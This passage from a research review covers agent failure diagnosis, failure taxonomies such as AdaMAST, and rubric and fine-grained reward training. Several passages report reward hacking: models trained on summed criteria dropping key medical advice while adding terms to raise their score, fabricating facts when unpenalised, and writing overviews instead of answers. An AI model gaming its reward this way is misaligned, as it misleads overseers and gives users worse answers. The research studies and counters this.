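| TELBench | First error | GPT-5.4 | 14.9% | 20.8% |
| AgentErrata | Root-cause step | GPT-5.1 | 3.6% | 31.4% |
| AgentErrata | Type of failure | GPT-5.1 | 18.2% | 45.9% |

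The first two rows come from Raj and colleagues, who asked the model three more times to challenge its diagnosis and read parts of the record it had not yet examined. This raised Opus 4.8's score on TRAIL from 0.48 to 0.54. Taking a vote among four independent diagnoses cost almost twice as much and lowered the score from 0.48 to 0.43. On the short records of Who&When, there was little left to read, and the extra requests lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.52 to 0.44.

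Wang and colleagues' method lists the claims an agent relies on and checks whether the evidence in the run supports them. It greatly improved detection of faulty passages in general, but on the harder 40% of TELBench, GPT-5.4 still found the first error only 7.25% of the time.

The large gains on AgentErrata come from a system that divides the work much as MAF does, with a separate check for each of ten failure types. But Bi and colleagues built AgentErrata by inserting failures of those same ten types, and they counted a type as correct if any of the system's predictions matched. On 58 hand-built runs from Who&When, whose failures did not come from that list, the system with GPT-5.1 found the exact step in 13 cases, while a plain step-by-step check found it in 14.

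An agent that uses a diagnosis to repair its work will therefore often start from the wrong step. A list of likely failures partly avoids this problem, because the agent can use it without knowing where a particular run went wrong.

### Deriving a list from an agent's own runs

Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, argue that a general list cannot anticipate failures that depend on a system's roles or subject. Cemri also led the work on MAST. Their new method, AdaMAST, uses a model to write a separate list for each system, with failure types in three groups:

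- system-level failures, which call for a change to the program around the agents, such as a run that ends before the task is complete;
- role-specific failures, which call for a change to one agent or phase of work, such as a checking phase that ignores import errors;
- domain-specific failures, which call for more knowledge of the subject, such as a derivation that is numerically consistent but violates a physical law.

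The model first reads a sample of runs to identify the subject, the agents' roles and recurring behavior such as loops. It then proposes failure types for each group, merges duplicates and removes types that the runs do not support. Across 203 lists, this process reduced the median length from 24 types to 20.

Before the list is used, four models independently label five runs that were not used to build it, then discuss their labels. The list passes if their average agreement (Cohen's kappa) on the broad area of failure is at least 0.75 and the types cover enough of the failures. Otherwise, the program merges, adds or redefines types and repeats the test, for up to five rounds.

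Cemri and colleagues note that this test shows only that models can apply the list consistently. To check the list against human judgment, they compared models' labels with those four experts had given to 117 runs from *TRAIL* (2025). Models using AdaMAST's list agreed with the experts about broad areas of failure better than models using TRAIL's own hand-made list (kappa of 0.68 versus 0.52). Agreement on the 20 detailed categories was much lower, at about 0.34, even after the models had cited evidence and discussed their labels.

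### Checking for named failures during a run

The clearest comparison with free-text feedback uses SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit and test code, with GPT-5 as the model. The agent attempted the 50 real software issues in SWE-bench Verified Mini. Three of the four versions of the agent had to stop and review their work after exploring the code, after their first edits and before submitting.

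| What the agent used at each stop | Issues resolved | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| No stops | 25 | 50% |
| Free-text reflection | 30 | 60% |
| MAST's 14 types | 34 | 68% |
| AdaMAST's 30 types | 35 | 70% |

Stopping to reflect alone accounted for half of the ten-issue gain. MAST's failure types added four issues and the system's own list added one more, so 68% and 70% are practically the same.

Even AdaMAST's five-issue advantage over free-text reflection could be luck, since each version ran only once. Suppose AdaMAST resolved every issue that free-text reflection did, plus five others. If the two methods were equally good, each of those five issues would have an even chance of favoring either method, and all five would favor the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%. If each method resolved some issues that the other missed, the evidence is weaker still.

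AdaMAST had another advantage, because its list came from SWE-agent's runs on this same benchmark. MAST's authors had never seen those runs.

Naming a failure did not reliably prevent it. The final patches contained unwanted material in 13 cases without stops and in none with AdaMAST. But relying on improvised checks, which is also on AdaMAST's list of failure types, was the main failure in 12 cases without stops and 14 with AdaMAST.

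A second test used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Haiku 4.5. It attempted the same 50 issues three times:

| Version | Successful runs out of 150 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Claude Code | 96 | 64.0% |
| With MAST | 101 | 67.3% |
| With AdaMAST | 106 | 70.7% |

AdaMAST beat the ordinary agent in all three rounds, by five, four and one issues. The comparison didn't include a version with free-text reflection, so part of the gain may come from the extra stops.

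A smaller test on OfficeQA Pro, a set of questions about numbers in documents, controls best for those stops. Both versions of Claude Code had the same stops for reflection and repair, but only one had a list of 15 failure types derived from earlier runs. The version with the list answered 69 of 133 questions exactly right, compared with 59 for the other. It got 20 questions right that the other missed, and missed 10 that the other got right. A difference like this could arise by chance about 10% of the time. The lead shrank to one question when answers within 5% of the correct figure also counted, so most of the benefit was in getting the figure exactly right.

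### Redesigning an agent

AdaMAST's second use is to improve the design of an agent system. A program called AdaEvolve repeatedly has a model rewrite the system's code, tests the new versions and builds on the better ones. In standard AdaEvolve, the model reads a free-text reflection on the previous attempt, which AdaMAST replaces with the failure types that occurred and quotations from the runs. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

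| Benchmark | Problems | Searches per method | Before search | Free text | AdaMAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-CS (programming contests) | 132 | 1 | 20.8 | 26.0 | 32.7 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 655 | 1 | 84.6 | 87.9 | 91.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (science questions) | 40 | 2 | 21.3 | 35.0 | 42.5 |
| TheoremQA (university mathematics) | 30 | 4 | 39.0 | 60.0 | 65.0 |
| DROP (questions about a passage) | 30 | 5 | 80.3 | 88.2 | 91.7 |

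AdaMAST did better on all five benchmarks, but the gaps on the last three average only about 3, 1.5 and 1 problems. On OlympiadBench, which has the most problems, AdaMAST's design solved 602, compared with 586 for a design guided by MAST and 576 for free text. Each of these designs came from a single search, and a search can go well or badly by luck. The free-text search also ended after 26 rounds, while AdaMAST's ran for 97, although the paper describes the budgets as equal.

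The two kinds of feedback differed in content as well as form. According to the paper's appendix, the free-text feedback on OlympiadBench was based only on the previous design's score, so AdaMAST's search also had more information about what happened in the runs.

A control on TheoremQA removed this difference by presenting the same findings in three forms. Over three searches each, named types and raw excerpts from the runs both averaged 56.7%, while a prose summary averaged 61.1%. The prose summary's lead is four answers out of 90 and comes entirely from one good search. Cemri and colleagues attribute AdaMAST's value to working out the failure types once and then reusing them, rather than to the format of the feedback.

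Grouping the types made no clear difference either. The full three-group list beat a flat list by 3.3 points on TheoremQA and 1.7 on MMLU-Pro, or about one problem on each, and neither result is statistically conclusive.

### Choosing among finished runs

The third use is to pick the best of five recorded attempts at a task without knowing which succeeded. AdaMAST turns its failure types into simple checks, such as counting retries, and questions for a model to answer. A selection program then learns which checks and questions are informative. The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

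| Method | Terminus-2 | Claude Code | ForgeCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average single attempt | 61.8% | 57.5% | 81.8% |
| General model verifier | 71.2% | 61.2% | 86.5% |
| MAST's types | 68.5% | 69.0% | 88.8% |
| AdaMAST's types | 73.0% | 72.4% | 89.9% |
| Perfect choice | 77.5% | 80.5% | 89.9% |

AdaMAST leads MAST by about four tasks, three tasks and one task. The failure types seem to contribute little to this lead. When the researchers swapped in the list derived from OlympiadBench, the method scored 74.2% on Terminus-2 and 72.4% on Claude Code, at least as high as with the correct list. Knowing about errors in competition mathematics shouldn't help much with command-line work, so most of the gain probably comes from the simple checks and the selection program.

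In a related experiment, models had a list of failure types in their prompt and had to predict whether a run had succeeded. Making them go through the list one type at a time before deciding lowered their accuracy on TheoremQA by 13 to 24 points. They found real flaws in successful runs and wrongly concluded that the runs had failed.

### A general list or one for each system?

AdaMAST's lists differ. Across six domains, the average overlap between two lists was 0.14, measured as the number of shared types divided by the number of distinct types in the two lists combined. Two lists of 20 types each would have this overlap if they shared five. Some of the difference may come from the model's choice of types and names, so it would help to measure the overlap between two lists derived separately for the same system.

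The benefit of a custom list for performance is less certain. Compared with free-text reflection, MAST gained four issues on SWE-agent and AdaMAST gained five. On OlympiadBench, MAST gained ten problems and AdaMAST gained 26. In a small test on MMLU-Pro, the score was 37.8% with the matching list, and 33.3% and 35.6% with lists from two other domains. These results all favor the custom list, but another run could reverse them.

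I would therefore start with a general list, which takes no work to derive. AdaMAST needs at least 17 model calls to draft a typical list, plus the agreement test, which is little compute for an agent that runs thousands of times. People can also derive a list by hand. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites advice to read at least 100 runs, note the first failure in each that led to others, and group the notes into five to ten themes.

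### Repairing a run from its root cause

Some systems try to diagnose the particular run instead. *AgentDebug* combines this diagnosis with a fixed taxonomy of errors in memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system. It looks for the error that caused the others and gives the agent corrective feedback for another attempt. The reported relative improvement in task success is 26% across three benchmarks, but the agent receives the error's type, its location and the advice together, so this result doesn't show what the type contributes.

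In PIVOT, the agent looks for errors without a list of failure types. It writes a plan, compares it with what happens, and looks for the earliest step that the evidence no longer supports. It keeps the work before that step and redoes the rest. Before answering, it lists every requirement in the original request and checks each one.

Zhang and colleagues reran several methods with the same tools and models. These are the results for Claude Opus 4.6 on planning trips, shopping, and GAIA, a set of questions that require research:

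| Method | Outside feedback | Travel | Shopping | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct (one attempt) | None | 86.0 | 50.8 | 57.0 |
| SE-Agent (combines several attempts) | None | 82.8 | 53.7 | 56.4 |
| PIVOT | None | 89.3 | 55.8 | 64.8 |
| Self-Critique | Which runs failed | 87.3 | 70.0 | 68.5 |
| AgentDebug | Which runs failed | 86.1 | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| PIVOT, oracle | Which requirements failed | 96.2 | 98.3 | 71.5 |

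Without outside feedback, PIVOT beat ReAct in all 15 combinations of model and task. It also beat AgentDebug in 10 of them, even though AgentDebug had information on which runs had failed.

AgentDebug's diagnoses were often too crude to help. Across 874 diagnoses, it gave the same failure type in 57% and identified the first step as the source of the failure in 60%. About half of its suggested corrections only restated the name of the failure. This assessment comes from a competing team, but it is consistent with the low localization scores in other studies.

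Finding the root cause also mattered less to PIVOT than the final check of the requirements. Removing the root-cause step lowered the average travel score by 4.2 points, while removing the check lowered it by 13.3. The second figure probably overstates the check's value, because an incomplete version of PIVOT can evidently do worse than plain ReAct. Without the check, Opus 4.6 scored 76.4, compared with 86.0 with plain ReAct.

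The biggest improvement came from accurate feedback about the particular task. In the oracle version, the benchmark's checker listed the requirements that the agent's answer had failed, such as a hotel's price range, but didn't explain how to meet them. With this feedback, Opus 4.6 completed 118 of the 120 shopping tasks, up from 67 when PIVOT judged its own work. Some of that gain comes from knowing that an answer is wrong and when to stop. Testing a version of PIVOT in which the agent learns only whether its answer passed would show how much.

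## In training, do separate rewards for each kind of error beat one overall score?

Separate rewards have beaten one overall score in some experiments, but when both methods use the same criteria, the overall score has mostly done better. In the best-known experiment, people preferred the answer from the model trained with separate rewards 30.5% of the time and the answer from the model trained with an overall score 24.5% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. In a 2026 experiment on medical questions, a model trained on the sum of separately scored criteria gave worse advice than one trained on a single score for the same criteria, and much worse advice than the model gave before training.

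### One number for a long answer

A reward model scores a language model's answers, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers and the reward model learns to predict their preferences. It gives each answer one score, which the algorithm assigns to the answer's last word.

A single overall score doesn't show which part of the answer earned it. If nine sentences are good and one is false, a low score makes all ten less likely, and the model can learn which sentence was at fault only over many answers. People also find it hard to compare two long answers when one is false and the other is incomplete.

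In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a separate reward model for each of three error types. Given the relevant passages, a small model, T5-large, answered factual questions, and annotators marked the errors in its answers.

| Error type | Unit of text | Reward | Accuracy of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevance, repetition or incoherence | Part of a sentence, split at commas and semicolons | +1 or −1 | 69.6% |
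| Incorrect or unverifiable facts | Sentence | +1 or −1 | 77.8% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | A score | 70.9% (picking the more complete of two answers) |

The units reflect what annotators could agree on. Annotators seldom marked exactly the same stretch of text, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a false claim. They agreed less on which of two answers was better overall, and a reward model trained on those preferences predicted them correctly only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

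The reward for the token at position t is

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t = Tₖⱼ] · wₖ · Rₖ(x, y, j) − β · log(P(aₜ) / P₀(aₜ))

The index k runs over the error types, and j runs over the pieces of text that reward model k scores. The bracket equals 1 when token t is the last one in piece j and 0 otherwise, so each reward is given at the end of its piece. Rₖ is the score from reward model k, and wₖ is its weight. The last term penalizes drift from the original model's probabilities P₀, which helps keep the text fluent.

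Wu and colleagues illustrate this with the question of whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model's first sentence wrongly claims that it takes longer. The second correctly says that water boils at a lower temperature there. With weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness, and leaving out the penalty, the rewards are:

| | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Total |
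|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5 | – | −0.2 |
| True sentence | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 1.1 |

In the same illustration, the preference model gives the whole answer a score of −0.35. The training algorithm passes part of each reward back to earlier words, but never forward to later ones. With separate rewards, the false sentence therefore still gets some credit for the true sentence that follows it, but the true sentence isn't penalized for the false one. With a single score of −0.35 at the end, both sentences are penalized.

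### Better on each error, barely better overall

For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model on overall preferences from the same group of annotators, then had people judge both models' answers to 200 new questions. The 30.5% and 24.5% correspond to 61 and 49 questions, and the other 90 were ties. If the methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 30% of the time.

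The evidence on particular errors is stronger. Separate rewards produced the more complete answer on 39 questions and the less complete one on 19. Annotators also found fewer factual errors and fewer irrelevant or repeated passages with separate rewards. Preference training had made irrelevance and repetition worse than they were before training.

Error-specific feedback cost no more to collect than overall preferences, because annotators marked errors in only one answer per question instead of comparing four answers in pairs. Either task took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes, but separate rewards produced more factual and complete answers than training on human-written answers to every training question.

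Unlike the overall score, these rewards were each tied to one type of error, and most were given during the answer instead of at the end. Another experiment in the same paper changed only the timing. GPT-2 continued prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, and the reward came from Perspective API, the toxicity scorer that Gou and colleagues used in CRITIC. The reward was based either on a single score for the whole text or on the change in toxicity after each sentence. The most toxic of four continuations had an average toxicity of 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with the single score, and 0.081 after training with a score for each sentence.

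That experiment had only one error type, so the improvement from 0.130 to 0.081 came from the location and timing of the rewards. Some of the benefit in question answering may have the same source. A reward model that marked faulty sentences without naming the fault would have helped separate this effect from the effect of distinguishing error types, but Wu and colleagues didn't test one.

### When rewards conflict

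Wu and colleagues also removed one reward model at a time. The scores below come from the reward models themselves, so they are better evidence of what the language model learned to produce than of the quality of its output.

| Reward models used | Relevant parts | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
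| Without facts | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Each reward discouraged a shortcut that another reward encouraged. Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages into its answers, which made them very complete. Without the factual reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made things up.

Changing the weights has a similar effect. When Wu and colleagues lowered the weight on relevance from 0.4 to 0.2 and kept the others fixed, answers became 46% longer. The share of factual sentences rose from 76% to 86%, while the share of relevant parts fell from 64% to 43%. There was also a trade-off between rewards during training. Relevance rose quickly for the first 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered.

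Brevity and thoroughness conflict whether or not they are rewarded separately, because a short answer can't contain everything. An overall preference score combines them into one number, which obscures the trade-off. With separate rewards, a developer can set the weights to favor short answers in one product and thorough ones in another. But someone has to choose those weights, and poor weights can do as much damage as a poor reward model.

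### Naming the error or just detecting it?

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. Most give a step one score that covers both whether it is wrong and whether it leads towards the answer. Pala, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards*, split this up in a model called PathFinder-PRM. For each step, the model first makes two yes-or-no judgments:

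- Math: is the step free of errors such as a wrong calculation or a misapplied formula?
- Consistency: does it agree with the question and the earlier steps?

It then reads its own two labels and scores the step.

Pala and colleagues tested which part of this helped by training one version with a single "error" label instead of the two types, and another that scored each step directly.

| Version | PRMBench | ProcessBench | Guided search |
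|---|---|---|---|
| Two error types, then a score | 67.7 | 69.5 | 48.3 |
| One error label, then a score | 67.3 | 67.0 | 45.4 |
| Score only | 64.9 | 67.6 | 45.5 |

Of the three tests, only PRMBench suggests that it helps to look for errors before scoring but hardly matters what kind they are. PRMBench tests whether a model can detect subtle errors in steps, such as circular logic. Merging the error types lowered the score on it by only 0.4 points, while merging detection with scoring lowered it by 2.8. On ProcessBench, the test described earlier, in which a model finds the first error, merging the types lowered the score by 2.5 points, and the version with one error label did slightly worse than the version with none.

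In guided search, another model proposes several next steps and the reward model picks one. Merging the error types lowered the score by 2.9 points, but nearly all of that drop comes from two small competition sets, AIME and AMC, where the version with separate types solved about two and four more problems, respectively. On MATH, a much larger set, the merged version scored 1.6 points higher.

The benefit of separate detection also depends on the training data. When Pala and colleagues used only the part of their data with human correctness labels, the benefit shrank from 2.8 points to 0.6 on PRMBench and from 1.9 to 0.3 on ProcessBench. They never trained a solver against these rewards, so the results show only how well a reward model judges steps and chooses between them.

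### Rubrics and checklists as rewards

More recent work replaces a few trained reward models with a written list of criteria, or rubric, which a prompted model checks. A rubric can be different for every question. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI's models write rubrics of 7 to 20 items for questions in medicine and science, working from reference answers. They then compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In "explicit aggregation", a judge checks each criterion separately and a formula adds up the results:

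r = Σⱼ wⱼcⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't. In "implicit aggregation", the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10.

The single rating produced the strongest results overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as brittle, though easier to interpret. One of their own examples shows a likely reason. A patient has severe acidosis, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The rubric has seven items: two essential (weight 1.0 each), three important (0.7), one optional (0.3) and one pitfall to avoid (0.9). Stating the recommended dose is one of the essential items. An answer that meets every other criterion but never states the dose scores

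(5.3 − 1.0) / 5.3 = 81%

even though the dose was the question.

The rubric's criteria clearly helped. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written scoring criteria, training on a single overall rating gave a score of 23.9% without a rubric and 32.0% with one. The score was 35.9% if the model that wrote the rubric had seen a reference answer. The criteria's importance labels mattered much less, and the score was slightly higher without them (38.8% compared with 37.2%).

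Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, used checklists like those that can guide revision. A large model wrote a list of yes-or-no questions for each instruction, then scored two answers on every question. A program helped score requirements it could verify, such as including a given word. The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred example for training a smaller model. The table compares other ways of choosing the preferred answer on three tests of following instructions.

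| How the preferred answer was chosen | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge, one overall score | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge, average of four fixed qualities | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Skywork, a trained reward model | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist for each instruction | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The checklist beat the same judge's overall score by 3.6 to 8.0 points. The trained reward model did better than the checklist on Arena-Hard and far better on AlpacaEval, but it made the model worse on two other tests of detailed instructions. The paper's title is therefore broadly fair for tasks with detailed instructions.

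However, the judge giving the overall score did not have the checklist, so the gain could come from having the right criteria, from scoring them separately, or from the programs. Viswanathan and colleagues didn't include a judge that used the whole checklist to give one score, which would have shown whether separate scoring helps.

### The same criteria, added up or judged together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) makes this comparison. It trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions with identically worded criteria, changing only how they were turned into a reward. It then measured two scores on HealthBench. "Coverage" is the score on the benchmark's detailed criteria for each conversation, which resemble the training criteria. "Appropriateness" is the score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right, for instance by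 clearly stating an emergency referral.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Each criterion scored separately, then added | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria in groups, where a group counts only if all of it holds | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

The single score did better than the sum on both measures, by 10.7 points on appropriateness. These results are averages over three training runs, and the paper reports the same pattern in a model twice the size. However, every trained version gave less appropriate answers than the untrained model.

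The model trained on the sum wrote answers four times as long as before. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care shouldn't be buried in text. A version with answers 42% shorter scored about the same on appropriateness (27.1), so length wasn't the underlying cause. Changing the weights didn't help either. Training on example answers to the same kind of question, with no reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the questions weren't the cause.

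A test of the reward before any training suggests what went wrong. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and rescored them. Mentioning a relevant item without analyzing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore gain by dropping the main advice and adding a few medical terms. With grouped criteria, the same unanalyzed mention lowered the reward by 0.3.

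The arithmetic of grouping explains the difference. In a sum, meeting one more criterion always adds the same amount. Suppose instead that three criteria of equal weight form a group, and that the model meets them independently with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. A small increase in p₁ is then worth

3 × p₂ × p₃

times what it would be worth in the sum. If the model usually fails the other two (p₂ = p₃ = 0.2), an easy point is worth only 12% as much as before. If it usually meets them (0.9 each), completing the group is worth 2.4 times as much.

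The results vary by subject. In dialogue, the single score also beat the sum of separate rewards in all three runs. In science, neither a single score nor grouping the criteria recovered more than 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, and only rewriting the criteria into broader ones did much better. In creative writing, the sum raised the quality score by 16.0 points, but the researchers couldn't establish why.

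All these scores come from model judges, which don't always agree. Two judges given no criteria both preferred the untrained model's medical answers to those of the model trained on the sum. For science answers, one judge preferred the untrained model in 90% of comparisons and the other in 1%. The medical result is therefore fairly solid, but the science result depends on the judge.

### Why not always use a single score?

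A single score also has drawbacks, and *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) makes the statistical case for scoring criteria separately. If a judge's errors on M equally weighted criteria are independent and about equally large, averaging the scores reduces the error by a factor of √M, so 16 criteria cut it to a quarter. Averaging doesn't cancel errors that the criteria share, and the studies of judges described earlier suggest that many errors are shared.

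Separate scores also give partial credit, which helps early in training, when almost every answer is poor. Many training methods sample several answers to the same question and make the better ones more likely, so the model learns nothing if all the answers get the same reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a version of its method with all the criteria merged into one group. In that version, about two-thirds of the sets of answers had identical rewards, and coverage was 1.5 points lower than with several groups.

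Developers can also keep the separate judgments and combine them differently. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is a weighted sum, but it drops to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. The acidosis answer without a dose would earn nothing instead of 81%. The disadvantage is that it would earn no more than an answer that got everything wrong.

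A plain sum also ignores which criteria an answer met. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from exam scoring that treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about the answer's overall quality. The method scored an average of 1.7 points higher than a standard training method over four sets of questions, and 2.8 to 5.6 points higher on difficult criteria in medicine and science. All of this requires separate labels for each criterion. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that you can use an answer's results on each criterion to work out which of two answers is better, but the reverse isn't possible.

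Criteria with equal weights may still influence the reward unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) considers judges that return a degree of confidence instead of a yes or no. If meeting one criterion moves the judge's score from 0.1 to 0.9, while meeting another moves it from 0.4 to 0.6, the judge ranks answers correctly on both, but the first criterion has four times as much influence on the reward.

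### Learning one criterion too well

Training can also push a model to satisfy a criterion in unintended ways. In early experiments by Viswanathan and colleagues, models sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. The researchers added a criterion to every checklist that the response should address the request directly and stay on topic.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write short stories using one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence or character development. The score on that criterion rose throughout the 200 training steps, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

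Their remedy is to add a new criterion every 100 steps, before the model has had time to exploit the last one. The newest criterion gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest. They also replaced absolute scores with comparisons. The model writes eight stories from the same prompt, and a judge compares each with the other seven on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. The table shows how often the trained model's stories beat the untrained model's in one benchmark:

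| Judging method | All criteria from the start | Criteria added one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |

Comparing the stories helped much more than introducing the criteria gradually. Gradual introduction added 4.3 points, less than the 7.1-point difference between the best and worst orders of the criteria (81.0% and 73.9%).

On HealthBench the pattern reversed. Absolute scores improved results by 8.3% with the whole list and by 13.4% with criteria added one at a time. Comparisons raised the second gain only to 14.6%. Motwani and colleagues suggest that medical criteria, such as whether an answer lists all the side effects, are easier to score on their own than literary ones.

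This is the best evidence here for scoring criteria separately, and it seems to conflict with the medical result in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*. Gains were even larger on the physicians' consensus criteria, at 23.9% when absolute scores were added one at a time. But Motwani and colleagues trained and tested on different parts of that same consensus set, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* kept those criteria out of training. Motwani and colleagues also changed both the schedule and the scoring, so the gains may not come from separate scoring.

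### Criteria that miss what people care about

Detailed feedback can also fail because its list of attributes is wrong. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) studied reward models for image generators, using about 5,000 images that people had rated for how well each suited a purpose, such as a phone background. One reward model learned to predict the overall rating directly. The others first predicted up to 12 attributes, such as whether the image was distorted or matched the nouns in the prompt, and then combined those predictions into an overall rating.

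The direct model predicted people's ratings better than the detailed model did. But people had no clear preference between the images that the two types of reward model picked. They chose the direct model's pick 25.6% of the time and the detailed model's 24.9%, and were unsure in the rest. Only the overall ratings came from people. AI systems supplied the attribute labels and may have judged the images differently, yet some accounts treat the result as a failure of detailed human feedback.

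To remove that uncertainty, Collins and colleagues created an artificial target by labeling images good or bad with a simple rule based on three attributes: photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model that learned those three attributes now beat the direct one. Adding other attributes made little difference, but a model that learned only the other attributes did far worse.

Wu and colleagues chose their three error types by hand for one task, and list this effort as a limitation. Gunjal and colleagues found that a fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than rubrics written for each question, because it left out what each question required. A fixed list can still work if it suits the subject. In the HealthBench experiment by Motwani and colleagues, training on 13 general criteria drawn from the benchmark's own rubrics did slightly better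 than training on a separate rubric for each conversation (14.6% compared with 13.5%).

Detailed labels can also take a long time to collect. In the image study, people took 53 seconds on average to make an overall comparison. They took 56 seconds just to judge whether an image was distorted, and 186 seconds to judge all eight image qualities, about three and a half times as long as the overall comparison. For five of the eight qualities, they were unsure of their answer more than 60% of the time.

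## Can written feedback about errors be used to train a model?

Yes, and models trained with written feedback have mostly beaten models trained only on pass-or-fail rewards, by roughly 2 to 8 points in math and programming and by much more on some logic puzzles. It is less clear whether describing the error causes the improvement. The feedback was often paired with a correct solution or written by a much stronger model, and none of the comparisons varied the error-specific content while keeping the feedback the same length.

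### What a pass-or-fail reward leaves out

For math and code, reward-only training often uses a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 or 0. In a common version, the "advantage" of answer i is its reward minus the group's average:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one of four answers is right, its tokens all get +0.75 and the tokens of the other three get −0.25. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

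Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the example of a program that crashes during testing. The error message identifies the error (division by zero), the line and the input that caused it, but GRPO reduces all of this to a reward of 0.

### How many attempts can a better message save?

*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) works out how much such information can help in principle. The learner has to find a hidden sequence of L steps, with S options for each step. A four-digit code, for example, has L = 4 and S = 10. The last column assumes that the guesser never repeats a digit they know to be wrong.

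| Feedback after a wrong attempt | How the difficulty grows | Most attempts needed for the code |
|---|---|---|
| "Wrong" | Sᴸ | 10,000 |
| Position of the first wrong digit | S × L | 37 |
| That position and the correct digit | L | 5 |
| The whole code | Constant | 2 |

If you learn only whether each guess at a four-digit code is right or wrong, you may have to try all 10,000 codes. If you also learn the first wrong position, you can work out the digits one at a time, from left to right. Each digit can be wrong at most nine times, so you need at most 4 × 9 + 1 = 37 attempts. For a password of eight lowercase letters, knowing the first wrong position cuts the maximum from about 209 billion attempts to 201.

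The general version of this argument uses a measure called the transfer eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest series of attempts in which each new attempt could still be informative. An attempt could be informative if two explanations fit all the earlier feedback but predict different rewards for that attempt. Xu and colleagues prove that if the feedback distinguishes between explanations at least as well as the reward does, learning from the feedback is no harder by this measure than learning from the reward.

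The proof assumes that the true explanation is among those the learner considers, that the learner can interpret the feedback, and that the feedback is not systematically misleading. Real models may not meet these conditions. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, models often chose a multiple-choice option again after being told it was wrong, which the person guessing the code never does.

None of the four kinds of feedback names an error type. Naming one is useful to the extent that it rules out options that the location leaves open. In the case of the code, if the message says that the first wrong digit is too low, you can rule out about half of the remaining digits with each attempt, so the maximum falls from 37 attempts to 13. Calling the error a "digit error" leaves the maximum at 37.

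*Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback* (2026) tests a related method on Mastermind, a code-guessing game. The method uses feedback to identify a hidden constraint, then tests that constraint before relying on it. Guesses guided by these constraints needed fewer tests as the number of possible codes grew. In a movie recommendation task, the method succeeded within 20 attempts 73% of the time, compared with at most 42% for the prompting methods tested.

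### Using the model as its own teacher

Hübotter and colleagues turn written feedback into a training signal with a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). It works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, as in GRPO.
2. The environment, such as a set of unit tests, returns feedback on each answer.
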